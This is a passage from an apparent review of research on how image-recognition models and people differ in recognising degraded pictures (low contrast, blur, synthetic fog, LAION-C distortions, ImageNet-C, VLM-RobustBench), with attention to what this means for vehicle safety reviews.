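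Part of the measured difficulty came from the file format. Geirhos and colleagues had saved the low-contrast images as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space. When they repeated the test with a format that loses information only through rounding, the networks improved on average, and three people who retook the test improved by 2.7 percentage points. A vehicle that compresses its camera images before analysing them might lose faint objects in the same way.

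By 2021, the best models were more accurate than people under some conditions, including reduced contrast. The models' training pictures probably explain much of this. Among models that learned without labels, three versions of SimCLR did unusually well at low contrast. SimCLR is trained on altered copies of photographs, some with distorted colours, and ordinary networks trained on the same altered copies did equally well. Geirhos and colleagues also think that CLIP's training pictures, which came from the web, probably included low-contrast ones.

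Cai and colleagues found that models do not share people's sensitivity to barely visible patterns. Their experiment did not test recognition, so these results do not contradict that finding.

### The retest of 2021

The 2021 study covered 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures, with 85,120 trials from 90 people. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 experiments, and the other five included sketches, silhouettes and photographs in the style of paintings. In 2018 each person had seen a different selection of pictures, so the results could be used to compare accuracy but not individual errors. In 2021 several people saw the same pictures, and the models were tested on those pictures too.

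The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People remained ahead on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of these, blur matters most for bad weather, because water on a lens can cause it. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded in a later review that none of the 52 models came close to people on blurred pictures.

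The number of training pictures mattered more than the design of the network. Networks trained only on the usual ImageNet set of about 1.3 million photographs mostly did worse than people. Standard designs did far better when trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures. One of them, Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, beat people by a wide margin on average. Neither networks nor people, then, always cope better with damaged pictures, and a good result for a model trained on a huge collection does not show that a model trained on a smaller collection will do as well.

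The averages leave out every condition in which people scored below 20%. This makes sense for comparing errors, since comparing a model with people who are guessing reveals little. But it also removes the pictures most likely to be hard only for people. For example, the 2021 scores exclude the 1% contrast condition in which VGG-16 scored 17.5%. The averages therefore can't show how often a model could have recognized images in conditions where people mostly couldn't.

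### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

Models trained on web pictures might have done well only because they had already learned from similar damage. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to rule this out as far as possible, with six artificial distortions at five strengths each:

- Mosaic replaces every tile of the picture with a different small photograph of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
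- Glitched moves sections sideways and pulls the colours apart.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with coloured figures.
- Stickers covers it with scraps of other photographs.

Nineteen people each judged 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400 trials. They again chose among 16 categories, but had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 more to answer, so the comparison no longer depended on a brief glance. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and fine-tuned one of them on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the models listed individually in the paper, and the last two columns show the fine-tuned model before and after fine-tuning.

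| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

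The best models roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions and scored far higher on the other three. The best person's lead on mosaics is too small to be reliable, because a score from 300 pictures is uncertain by about six points either way. However, people outperformed every model on vertical lines at the strongest setting.

The best model averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, fell between the best and the average person, at 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 (a common older design) trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

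The luminance checkerboard is a convincing example of a degradation that makes pictures hard only for people. The average person recognised about half of the pictures, while one model recognised nearly all of them. Li and colleagues suggest that such models can extract information from the light and dark squares separately. An engineer who ruled these pictures out by eye would have excluded a condition that the model handled almost perfectly.

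The sticker results call for more caution. The stickers cover about two thirds of the object at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest, so Li and colleagues think that successful models probably rely on what remains visible of the background. This might not help a vehicle, because although water is a good clue to a boat, road is a poor clue to whether a pedestrian is standing on it.

Fine-tuning showed that the damaged pictures often still contained enough information to recognise the object, but the model had not learned to use it. On vertical lines at the strongest setting, the model's accuracy rose from 19.4 to 90.0%. On stickers at the strongest setting, it rose only from 8.1 to 14.3%, so either little information remained or the training could not extract it. The paper's figures for the separate strengths imply starting averages of about 12% for geometric shapes and 45% for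 stickers, which differ from the averages it reports, but accuracy rose clearly on both distortions either way.

Li and colleagues do not recommend such training as a way to make models robust, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model used features that people would not use. Its scores still matter for judging difficulty, because a person's or a model's failure on a picture does not prove that the picture is unrecognisable.

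### Equal accuracy with different errors

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks at equal accuracy by giving people noisier pictures. At one level, both were right about 46% of the time, but people saw more than three times as much noise as the networks. If people and networks had found the same things difficult, they should have confused the same categories. They did on clear or nearly clear pictures, but their confusions diverged as noise increased. Their confusions also diverged as contrast was reduced.

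The 2021 study also checked whether people and models made errors on the same pictures. On the 12 image sets where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, but on the other five, including blur, they did. Overall, Wichmann and Geirhos put the error consistency, κ, between people and even the best models at about half that between two people.

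Xu and colleagues reanalysed the human data from 2021 after grouping the conditions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. For almost every model, people still agreed more with one another than with the model. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the most consistently similar to people. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, were often more accurate than older networks, but their errors resembled people's the least under mild damage. Under severe blur or noise, the older networks' κ with people was close to zero.

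Unusually, people agreed strongly about which pictures they could not recognise even when contrast was reduced to 5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that people and models may also fail on many of the same low-contrast pictures, but give different wrong answers. This gives some support, in the condition nearest to fog, to the assumption that people and models find the same pictures difficult. If so, a reviewer could better guess which faint objects a model will get wrong, but not what it will mistake them for.

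For LAION-C, Li and colleagues report κ values between people and models from 0 to 0.4, although the caption of their chart gives 0.15 to 0.45. They take this as evidence that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. Only one person saw each picture, so the figures cannot be compared with agreement between people. Some of the accuracies were also far apart, which keeps κ low. On the checkerboard, the best model was right on 98.6% of the pictures and the average person on 53.1%. With those accuracies, κ could not exceed about 0.03 even if the model failed only on pictures that the person also got wrong. The matched comparison from 2017 does not have this problem, but it used much older networks.

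Networks agree much more with one another than with people, particularly if they have learned from the same pictures. On sketches, two different designs trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had a κ of 0.74, while two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different pictures had a κ of 0.44. On photographs in the style of paintings, the figures for the same pairs were 0.56 and 0.09. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, clues that work in the training set but not in general. Testing another network with similar training may therefore be a better way to predict where a network will fail than asking a person.

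### Fog and rain themselves

None of the experiments by Dodge and Karam, Geirhos and colleagues, or Li and colleagues used fog or rain. Reduced contrast imitates some effects of fog, and blur imitates some effects of a wet lens, but nothing in these tests resembles streaks of falling rain, spray or reflections from a wet road.

In a 2026 study, Mohamed and Huang added fog to each of 20 street photographs with two programs and asked 22 people without special training which version looked more realistic. Participants preferred the fog from the researchers' own program, especially in the sky and in distant parts of the scene. This result is useful for choosing a fog simulator, but the study measured neither human difficulty nor judged difficulty, because it did not ask participants to find objects in the fog or say how hard that would be.

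The gap could be filled by assuming that results for reduced contrast also hold for fog. This is fairly reasonable for people, who coped well even with eidolons they had never seen before, but much riskier for networks. Networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another that looked almost the same, so a network that handles a uniform loss of contrast may still fail when the loss increases with distance, as it does in fog.

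## Clear images that people find easy and models get wrong, and the reverse

A network trained on few similar pictures can misidentify an object in a sharp, well-lit photograph, even if anyone could name it at once. The time people need to recognise a photograph helps predict whether a model will get it wrong, but models also make mistakes on photographs that people recognise almost instantly. People are not good at guessing which ones, so an engineer cannot reliably sort fair-weather scenes by eye into those a model will get right and those it will get wrong.

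### Viewing time and model accuracy

The best evidence for shared difficulty comes from Mayo and colleagues, who measured minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which half the participants could name the object. In their experiment, 2,647 people made 200,382 judgements of 4,771 photographs, shown for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.

Online participants used their own computers, and slow monitors probably showed the briefest photographs for about twice the intended time. Mayo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a laboratory, with 12 people and 200 of the photographs. Accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half as high as online, but at 10 seconds it was close to 100%, about ten points higher. At the exposures in between, the results of the two experiments agreed.

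Mayo and colleagues then tested dozens of models on the same photographs. Every model did worse on the photographs people took longest to recognise than on those they recognised fastest. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 and a large version of CLIP, with the photographs grouped by minimum viewing time.

| Model and photographs | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
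| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4 | 95.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 80.3 | 79.7 | 62.9 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 27.0 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 98.1 | 96.9 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| CLIP, ObjectNet | 96.6 | 94.2 | 91.1 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 70.1 |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50's error rate rose from about 6% on the photographs people recognised fastest to 35% on those they recognised slowest. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the viewing time for each photograph is a rough estimate and some photographs must have ended up in the wrong group. Nobody had picked these photographs for being hard. The photographs that people need longest to recognise are a good place to start looking for clear images that a model is likely to get wrong.

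Viewing time is a much worse guide to model errors when the photographs come from different collections. People recognised ImageNet and ObjectNet photographs about equally well. But ResNet-50 misclassified 20% of the ObjectNet photographs that people recognised quickest, about the same error rate as on ImageNet photographs that took people 250 milliseconds. Its accuracy on the two collections differed by 14 percentage points for the photographs people recognised quickest and 38 for the slowest. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 and 4 points.

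Training explains at least part of this. After training on the usual ImageNet set, EfficientNet-L, another network design, correctly classified 75.2% of the ObjectNet photographs that people recognized quickest. When it had first learned from a larger version of ImageNet, it correctly classified 89.7% of the same photographs.

In the laboratory, people recognised even the photographs that needed the longest viewing time almost perfectly when they had ten seconds, while ResNet-50 got 73% of the slowest ObjectNet photographs wrong. An engineer who studies one of these photographs without a time limit will name the object and may well call the picture easy. Only a timed experiment would show that people find it difficult. Mayo and colleagues estimate that such an experiment costs a few hundred dollars per dataset.

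### What makes a photograph slow to recognise

*What takes the brain so long* (2020) offers a possible explanation for the extra time. In its experiments, people needed much longer, sometimes seconds, to recognise a small fragment of an object as well as they recognised the whole object in 50 milliseconds. According to the paper, a quick first pass is enough for a whole object because it offers many overlapping clues, but with a fragment the brain has to work out the object's inner parts and compare them with what it remembers. Overlapping clues should help a network too, which may be one reason the photographs people recognise fastest are usually easy for networks as well.

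Mayo and colleagues compared viewing time with three difficulty scores that they calculated from a ResNet-50:

- how late in training the network learned to classify the photograph
- how many layers of processing it needed before its answer settled
- how small a deliberate change to the pixels was enough to make it answer wrongly

All three scores correlated with viewing time. When people needed longer to recognize a photograph, the network tended to learn it later in training, reach its final prediction in a later layer, and be easier to fool with it.

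The match was only partial. Together, the scores sorted photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally large groups. According to the paper's introduction, the scores account for about half of the variance in difficulty, but sorting accuracy is a different measure and does not support that claim.

A bigger problem for predicting failures is that the first two scores correlated with human difficulty only among the photographs that the network classified correctly. Among the photographs it misclassified, how late the network had learned a photograph did not predict how long people needed to recognise it.

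Mayo and colleagues compared viewing time with human notes on 16 properties of the ImageNet photographs, including pose, brightness and whether something blocked the object, and found no clear trend there either. In their examples, the photographs that people needed longer to recognize often have awkward lighting or a partly hidden object, but they describe the hard images as atypical in innumerable ways. It is therefore difficult to specify in advance which clear scenes will be hard, even for people.

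### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A became the standard examples of clear photographs that people recognise and models do not. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes ObjectNet as 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual arrangements, with varied camera angles, poses and backgrounds. ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories. ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs in 200 categories, which its makers collected because standard models got them wrong.

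In 2019, the best models recognised only about 2% of ImageNet-A, according to The Next Web's *AI fails to recognize these nature images 98% of the time*. The way the makers chose the photographs made a low score almost inevitable. The score proves that there are photographs these models fail to recognise, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary photography.

Later models recognise most of these photographs. *Perception Encoder*, from April 2025, reports 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on the ObjectNet categories that overlap with ImageNet, for a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned web pictures and 22 million videos. The model scored lower on the ordinary ImageNet test, at 85.4%, though that test has five times as many categories to confuse. The photographs were therefore hard for models as they were built and trained in 2019, and a label such as "hard for AI" would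 soon have been out of date.

Small models still did poorly. SigLIP-B, whose image network has about a twentieth as many weights as the large model's, scored 76.2% on ImageNet but only 45.1% on ImageNet-A in the same comparison. A vehicle's computer may have room only for a small model, so the best published score is a poor guide to what that vehicle will recognise. Even the large model misclassified about one in eight ObjectNet photographs.

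### How the mistakes are distributed

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that models tended to make the same mistakes as one another but different mistakes from people. They tested whether pictures that are hard for people are also hard for models, and the reverse, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplane, cat and truck. They trained 13 models on labels from online workers, including the workers' mistakes. The workers' labels were correct about 82% of the time, and the models' were correct between 84.5% and 90.0% of the time.

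Liu and colleagues first sorted the photographs by how many models classified them correctly. Human accuracy hardly changed. The fitted line had a slope of 0.08, so people were only about eight percentage points more accurate on photographs that every model got right than on those that every model got wrong. Sorting by the models' confidence gave a slope of 0.11. Liu and colleagues then sorted the photographs by human difficulty, using how long people took to label them and how much they disagreed. Both people and models became clearly less accurate as the photographs got harder.

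An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people find 50 of 1,000 photographs hard. A model gets 25 of those wrong, and also 75 of the 950 that people find easy. Its error rate is 50% on the hard photographs and 8% on the easy ones, so human difficulty strongly predicts model error. Yet three quarters of the model's errors are on photographs that people find easy. If people correctly name half of the hard photographs and 98% of the easy ones, they will be right on 86% of the photographs the model gets wrong and about 97% of those it gets right, a difference of 11 points, which is about what Liu and colleagues measured.

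In this example, removing all the pictures that look hard to a person prevents a quarter of the errors. The remaining errors include cases like the pedestrian in reflective clothing.

Some of the workers' mistakes in the study were probably careless clicks that had nothing to do with the picture. These would flatten the slopes, so the slopes of 0.08 and 0.11 may somewhat understate the real overlap between human and machine difficulty. Carelessness can't explain all the mistakes, though, because the workers were less accurate on the photographs that a separate group of people took longer to label.

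### Pictures that are hard only for people

Given enough time, people recognise nearly all clear photographs, so few are hard only for people. The number rises when people see the photographs only briefly. In an experiment by Mayo and colleagues, the most accurate model correctly classified 85.5% of the ImageNet photographs that most participants could not name after seeing them for 250 milliseconds. This comparison favours the model, because it can finish its calculation, whereas the person loses sight of the picture.

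Around 2020, researchers found more extreme cases by testing networks on only part of the information in a picture. Carter and colleagues described networks that confidently classified a picture from a small, scattered fraction of its pixels, in which people could see no object. They called this overinterpretation. Wang and colleagues found that networks could identify some pictures from their finest detail alone, which looks almost blank to people. Both results suggest that a network can classify clear pictures well using clues that people ignore. Blur destroys fine detail first, so a model that depends on that detail could be accurate on a dry day and fail when the lens is wet.

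In the Tübingen experiments, however, people did better than the networks of 2018 on photographs with the coarse patterns removed, so networks did not have a general advantage with fine detail. By 2021, the best models had overtaken people on this task.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* gives examples of noisy images, from a set of 4,800, that were hard for people but relatively easy for classifiers. At most one of six people named each image correctly, and all six were unsure. The examples were hand-picked, however, and the experimenters had adapted the classifiers to the noise to varying degrees. The luminance checkerboard in LAION-C is stronger evidence because the result covers a whole set of images.

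### Predicting a model's mistakes

An engineer who can predict which pictures a model will get wrong doesn't need to find those pictures hard. Several experiments have asked people to make such predictions, rather than judge how hard the pictures are.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, showed people photographs from ImageNet and ImageNet-A and asked which of two labels a ResNet-50 had assigned. When the network was wrong, the options were its label and the true one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one photograph of an accordion. The paper's statistical model implies that a typical participant predicted about 97% of the network's correct answers but only 26% of its errors on ImageNet-A and 27% on ImageNet, where random guessing would have predicted half. Folke and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume the classifier is right.

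Another group of participants also saw maps of the areas that had most influenced the network. They correctly predicted about 49% of its ImageNet-A errors, more than participants who hadn't seen the maps but no better than a coin flip.

*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with the same kind of photograph. In five experiments, people predicted which natural photographs models would misclassify and what the models would mistake them for. Some of these mistakes make sense once someone points them out, such as mistaking a bird casting a shadow for a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom. Mayo and colleagues mention similar work in which people could distinguish images that every model gets right from those that no model does.

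Differences in the questions experimenters asked probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone asked which photographs will fool a model is already looking for errors, whereas participants in the study by Folke and colleagues first had to suspect one. The choice of pictures also matters. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could often pick the label a network had given to a picture designed to fool it. In one experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a label from another of the 48 pictures. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), people's choices for newly made pictures resembling television static agreed with the networks' only as often as expected by chance.

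In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), which comes closer to an engineer's task, 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label each photograph as baseball, and were told its answer after each one. The classifier was right on 14 of every 20 photographs, so anyone who always assumed it was right would have scored 14. Practice with feedback helped only slightly. People who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0 in the first round, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, although they recognised about 98% of the photographs correctly themselves.

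A second group also saw the four photographs most similar according to the network's internal description. By the third round, they averaged 14.3, barely above the score for always trusting the classifier. Seeing those neighbours also reduced their own recognition from about 99% to 92–93%. Glasgow and colleagues had chosen many photographs with misleading neighbours, so people might do better on an ordinary selection.

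People find it hard to predict which pictures a model will get wrong. Recognition feels effortless, so nobody can list the clues they used, let alone the clues a network uses. People also can't tell from a photograph whether the training set contained enough pictures like it. They can only go by how hard the picture is for them to recognize, which is a fair guide to only some of the pictures a model will get wrong.

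Safety reviewers may also judge a system by where people are in the scene, not only by its errors. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants scenes beside railway tracks in which a simulated detector had missed either someone who was hard to see or someone in plain sight. The type of miss affected the ratings, but people's position relative to the tracks affected them most, even though Müller had told participants that the system could not take danger into account and only had to find people.

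### The same habit with language models

People make the same assumption about systems that work with text. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though their expectations fell about half as steeply with human difficulty as when they were predicting another person's performance. ChatGPT 3.5 is now far out of date, and its errors are a poor guide to those of newer models, but the experiment is mainly about what people expect.

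Seeing results did not fully correct those expectations. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones, but at the end 34% of participants still gave both kinds to the AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

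When Dreyfuss and Raux removed the AI's name and other human touches and called it a "black box", the share of participants who gave it all the problems fell to 15%. The share who made the best choice, giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, rose from 55% to 73%.

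## Benchmarks that add synthetic fog, rain and other damage

A photographer can't capture the same street at the same moment both with and without fog, but a program can imitate such a pair by adding fog to a clear photograph. If the original photographs are already labelled, researchers can test a model on tens of thousands of foggy versions without relabelling them. The results depend heavily on how the program draws the fog and how much the designers chose to add.

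### How ImageNet-C draws fog, frost and snow

ImageNet-C applies its 15 corruptions to the standard ImageNet test photographs. Four count as weather: fog, frost, snow and a change in brightness. Rain is not included, but Hendrycks and Dietterich supply an extra corruption, spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. Spatter does not count towards the main score.

To make fog, the program first draws a random cloud pattern, different for every picture. It starts with widely spaced points, fills the gaps by averaging neighbours and adding a random amount, and repeats this on finer and finer grids. It then mixes the cloud with the photograph. In the version of the code in YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning package, each pixel of a photograph that contains pure white becomes

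pixel = (scene + c × cloud) / (1 + c)

where c sets the severity and the cloud varies between 0 and 1. With t = 1/(1 + c), this is scene × t + cloud × (1 − t), which is the fog equation with a patchy cloud in place of even airlight. In real fog, t falls with distance. Here it is the same for every pixel, so a lamp post two metres away fades as much as the hills behind it.

The table gives t, the share of the photograph's contrast that remains, as a percentage. It also covers the reduced-contrast corruption and fog in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark for very small pictures.

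| Severity | Fog, ImageNet-C | Reduced contrast, ImageNet-C | Fog, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 83 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 67 |
| 3 | 29 | 20 | 57 |
| 4 | 29 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 40 |

Severity numbers are of little use for comparing benchmarks. The strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C leaves as much contrast as the weakest in ImageNet-C. Within ImageNet-C, fog leaves the same contrast at severities 3 and 4, and the only change is a rougher cloud texture.

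For frost, the program lays part of a picture of ice crystals over the photograph. At severity 1 it keeps the photograph at full brightness and adds the ice at 40%, and at severity 5 it keeps 60% and adds 75%. For snow, it makes the scene paler, scatters random bright specks over it and smears them roughly vertically. The specks are larger at severity 4 than at severity 5, because the settings change several things at once.

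### The error score and the first results

The score for a corruption compares the model with AlexNet. If E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

score = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error is the average score over all 15 corruptions. A score of 66 in fog means that the model made 66% as many errors as AlexNet did in fog, not that its error rate was 66%. Multiplying this percentage by AlexNet's error rate in fog, which Hendrycks and Dietterich also published, gives the model's actual error rate. The table shows the actual error rates for ResNet-50, in per cent.

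| Pictures | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's score | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43.5 | – | 24 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |

Fog more than doubled ResNet-50's error rate, but frost, snow and every kind of noise and blur in the set raised it more. The order of difficulty also depended on the network. Fog and glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, were about equally hard for AlexNet, but ResNet-50's error rate was about 20 percentage points higher with glass blur than with fog. Both networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, so even someone who knew the training set could not have predicted this difference from the test pictures.

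A second score first subtracts each network's error on clear pictures, to isolate the harm from the corruption. Fog added 38 points to AlexNet's error and 30 to ResNet-50's. Glass blur added 39 points to AlexNet's and 50 to ResNet-50's. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so better accuracy on clear pictures explained most of the apparent progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich called such classifiers "decidedly subhuman", but they did not test people on the same pictures.

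They also made ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The score is how often a network changes its answer between one frame and the next, which matters for a camera on a moving car. ResNet-50 changed its answer at about 7.5% of the steps in the snow sequences, 3% when the brightness changed, and 11% when the picture gradually changed size. Hardly anyone would stop recognising an object because of a slight change in size. The steps are not matched in strength, so the figures can't be used to rank the three changes.

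### A search for fog that changes the answer

Ozdag and colleagues tested whether fog alone could make a classifier fail. They took street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and added fog that thickens with distance, making several versions of each scene with different fog thickness and brightness. They gave these versions to Inception, an image classifier. When more than one version changed the label, they kept the one most similar to the clear scene.

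The tables list 62 scenes. Inception labelled the clear versions as a car, a traffic light or a bike, and the foggy versions as "fountain", "parking meter", "submarine" or "scuba diver". Unlike the changes made in the usual adversarial attacks, the fog was not designed pixel by pixel to deceive the network.

The 62 scenes prove that such failures exist, but how common they are is unknown because Ozdag and colleagues do not report how many scenes kept their label. The fog was not always slight, since their similarity scores imply a typical change of 22 to 95 brightness steps per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers assume that people would still recognise the scenes but did not check this. A single label also describes a street poorly. In one listed failure, the answer changed from "traffic light" to "minivan", and the scene may well have contained both.

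### Why training against noise can hurt in fog

Adding noise to the training pictures to prepare a network for a cheap sensor or a dark street can make the network worse at recognizing images in fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute this to the size of the patterns that each kind of damage changes.

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Low-frequency waves, which can be as wide as the whole frame, carry large shapes and gradual shading. High-frequency waves, which can be as narrow as a pixel or two, carry edges and texture. A network can learn from either kind. Some networks that Yin and colleagues trained and tested on only the low frequencies got more than 30% of ImageNet right, although the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Others, given only the high frequencies, got about 50%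 right from pictures that looked almost blank.

Yin and colleagues then subtracted each clear picture from its damaged copy and measured the waves that made up the difference. Gaussian noise contains waves of all sizes at equal strength. Natural pictures have most of their strength in the broad waves, so the noise obscures fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the broad waves.

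When a network is trained with noise, the fine detail in a picture changes each time the network is shown it. Because that detail is unreliable, the network learns to ignore it and use broad shapes and shading instead, which are what fog changes.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of five versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Two of them received only filtered pictures, with either the fine detail or the broadest patterns removed. AutoAugment is an automatically chosen mixture of alterations to the training pictures.

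| Pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Fine detail removed | Broadest patterns removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

Noise training raised accuracy on noisy pictures by 25 points and lowered it in fog by 10. The filter results support the explanation, because filtering changes which patterns the network can use without adding noise to its training. Removing fine detail raised accuracy slightly on noisy pictures and lowered it sharply in fog. Removing the broadest patterns did the reverse. Yin and colleagues also added one wave pattern at a time to clear pictures, and found that noise training made the network much less sensitive to fine waves but more sensitive to the broadest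 ones.

The size of fog's patterns does not fully explain its effect on networks. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise that had the same mix of broad and fine waves as fog, and the network became less accurate on fog at every severity. In the strongest fog, accuracy fell from 74.3 to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can ignore fine detail with little loss, because natural pictures contain so little of it, but cannot ignore the broad patterns that make up most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the normal statistics of a natural image, and that it is less obvious how to make networks robust to fog, haze and low contrast than to noise.

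Training on other kinds of damage did not help much in fog either. When Yin and colleagues trained networks on every corruption except the one they were testing, accuracy on shot noise, another kind of random speckle, rose from 67.7% to 93.4%. Accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, although it had less room to improve.

The results for AutoAugment show that the conflict between noise and fog is avoidable. It improved accuracy on both, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because they were too close to the test. But it slightly lowered accuracy under zoom blur, the smear a camera records when it moves quickly towards an object. An engineer who retrains a system for better night vision therefore has to test it in fog again, because no one can tell by looking at the two kinds of picture whether improving accuracy on one will lower it on the other.

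File format also affects accuracy. Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 identified 57% of foggy pictures correctly, while the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested identified 46%, although the two were equally accurate on clear pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved the damaged pictures as JPEGs, whereas Yin and colleagues added the damage in memory without compressing the pictures. The two networks may differ in other ways, but compression probably explains part of the gap, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that it had a similar effect on low-contrast pictures.

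### VLM-RobustBench

Newer models answer questions about pictures, and weather harms their performance less than several changes that people would barely notice. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 49 changes to pictures, 42 of them at low, mid and high severity. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in total. The main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 30 billion weights.

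The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a broad test of understanding pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which is closer to a university exam. Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without the pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench, from about 88%, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

High-severity darkening cut brightness to a tenth, which makes an ordinary photograph look almost black. It lowered the models' MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points. Low-severity glass blur, which looks like a slight roughness, lowered them by 8.1. A separate table in the paper gives a 4.0-point drop for darkening in the three Qwen models. That figure looks like a mistake, since only about 3.1% of their answers went from right to wrong, but even 4.0 is well below the 7.0-point drop that low-severity glass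 blur caused in the same models.

Glass blur, unusually, did less harm at higher severity. The Qwen models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points as severity rose through the three levels. The program swaps neighbouring pixels and blurs the picture, but the published settings list only the width of the blur. If the amount of swapping stays the same, a wider blur would smooth over the jagged edges that swapping creates. The "low" setting might then produce the roughest images, and the odd result would be partly due to how the designers numbered the levels.

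Enlarging the picture by interpolation was the most harmful change, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points at high severity. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, lowered them by 23 to 29. Saxena and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that both changes disturb the small square patches that most of these models divide a picture into, whereas darkening or noise leaves every patch in its place.

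Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions caused. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points, and mirroring the picture lowered them by 6.9. Some of this loss may not be due to the models. An upside-down picture changes the right answer to a question about what is above what, and inverted colours change the answer to a question about colour, so such changes are not strictly corruptions.

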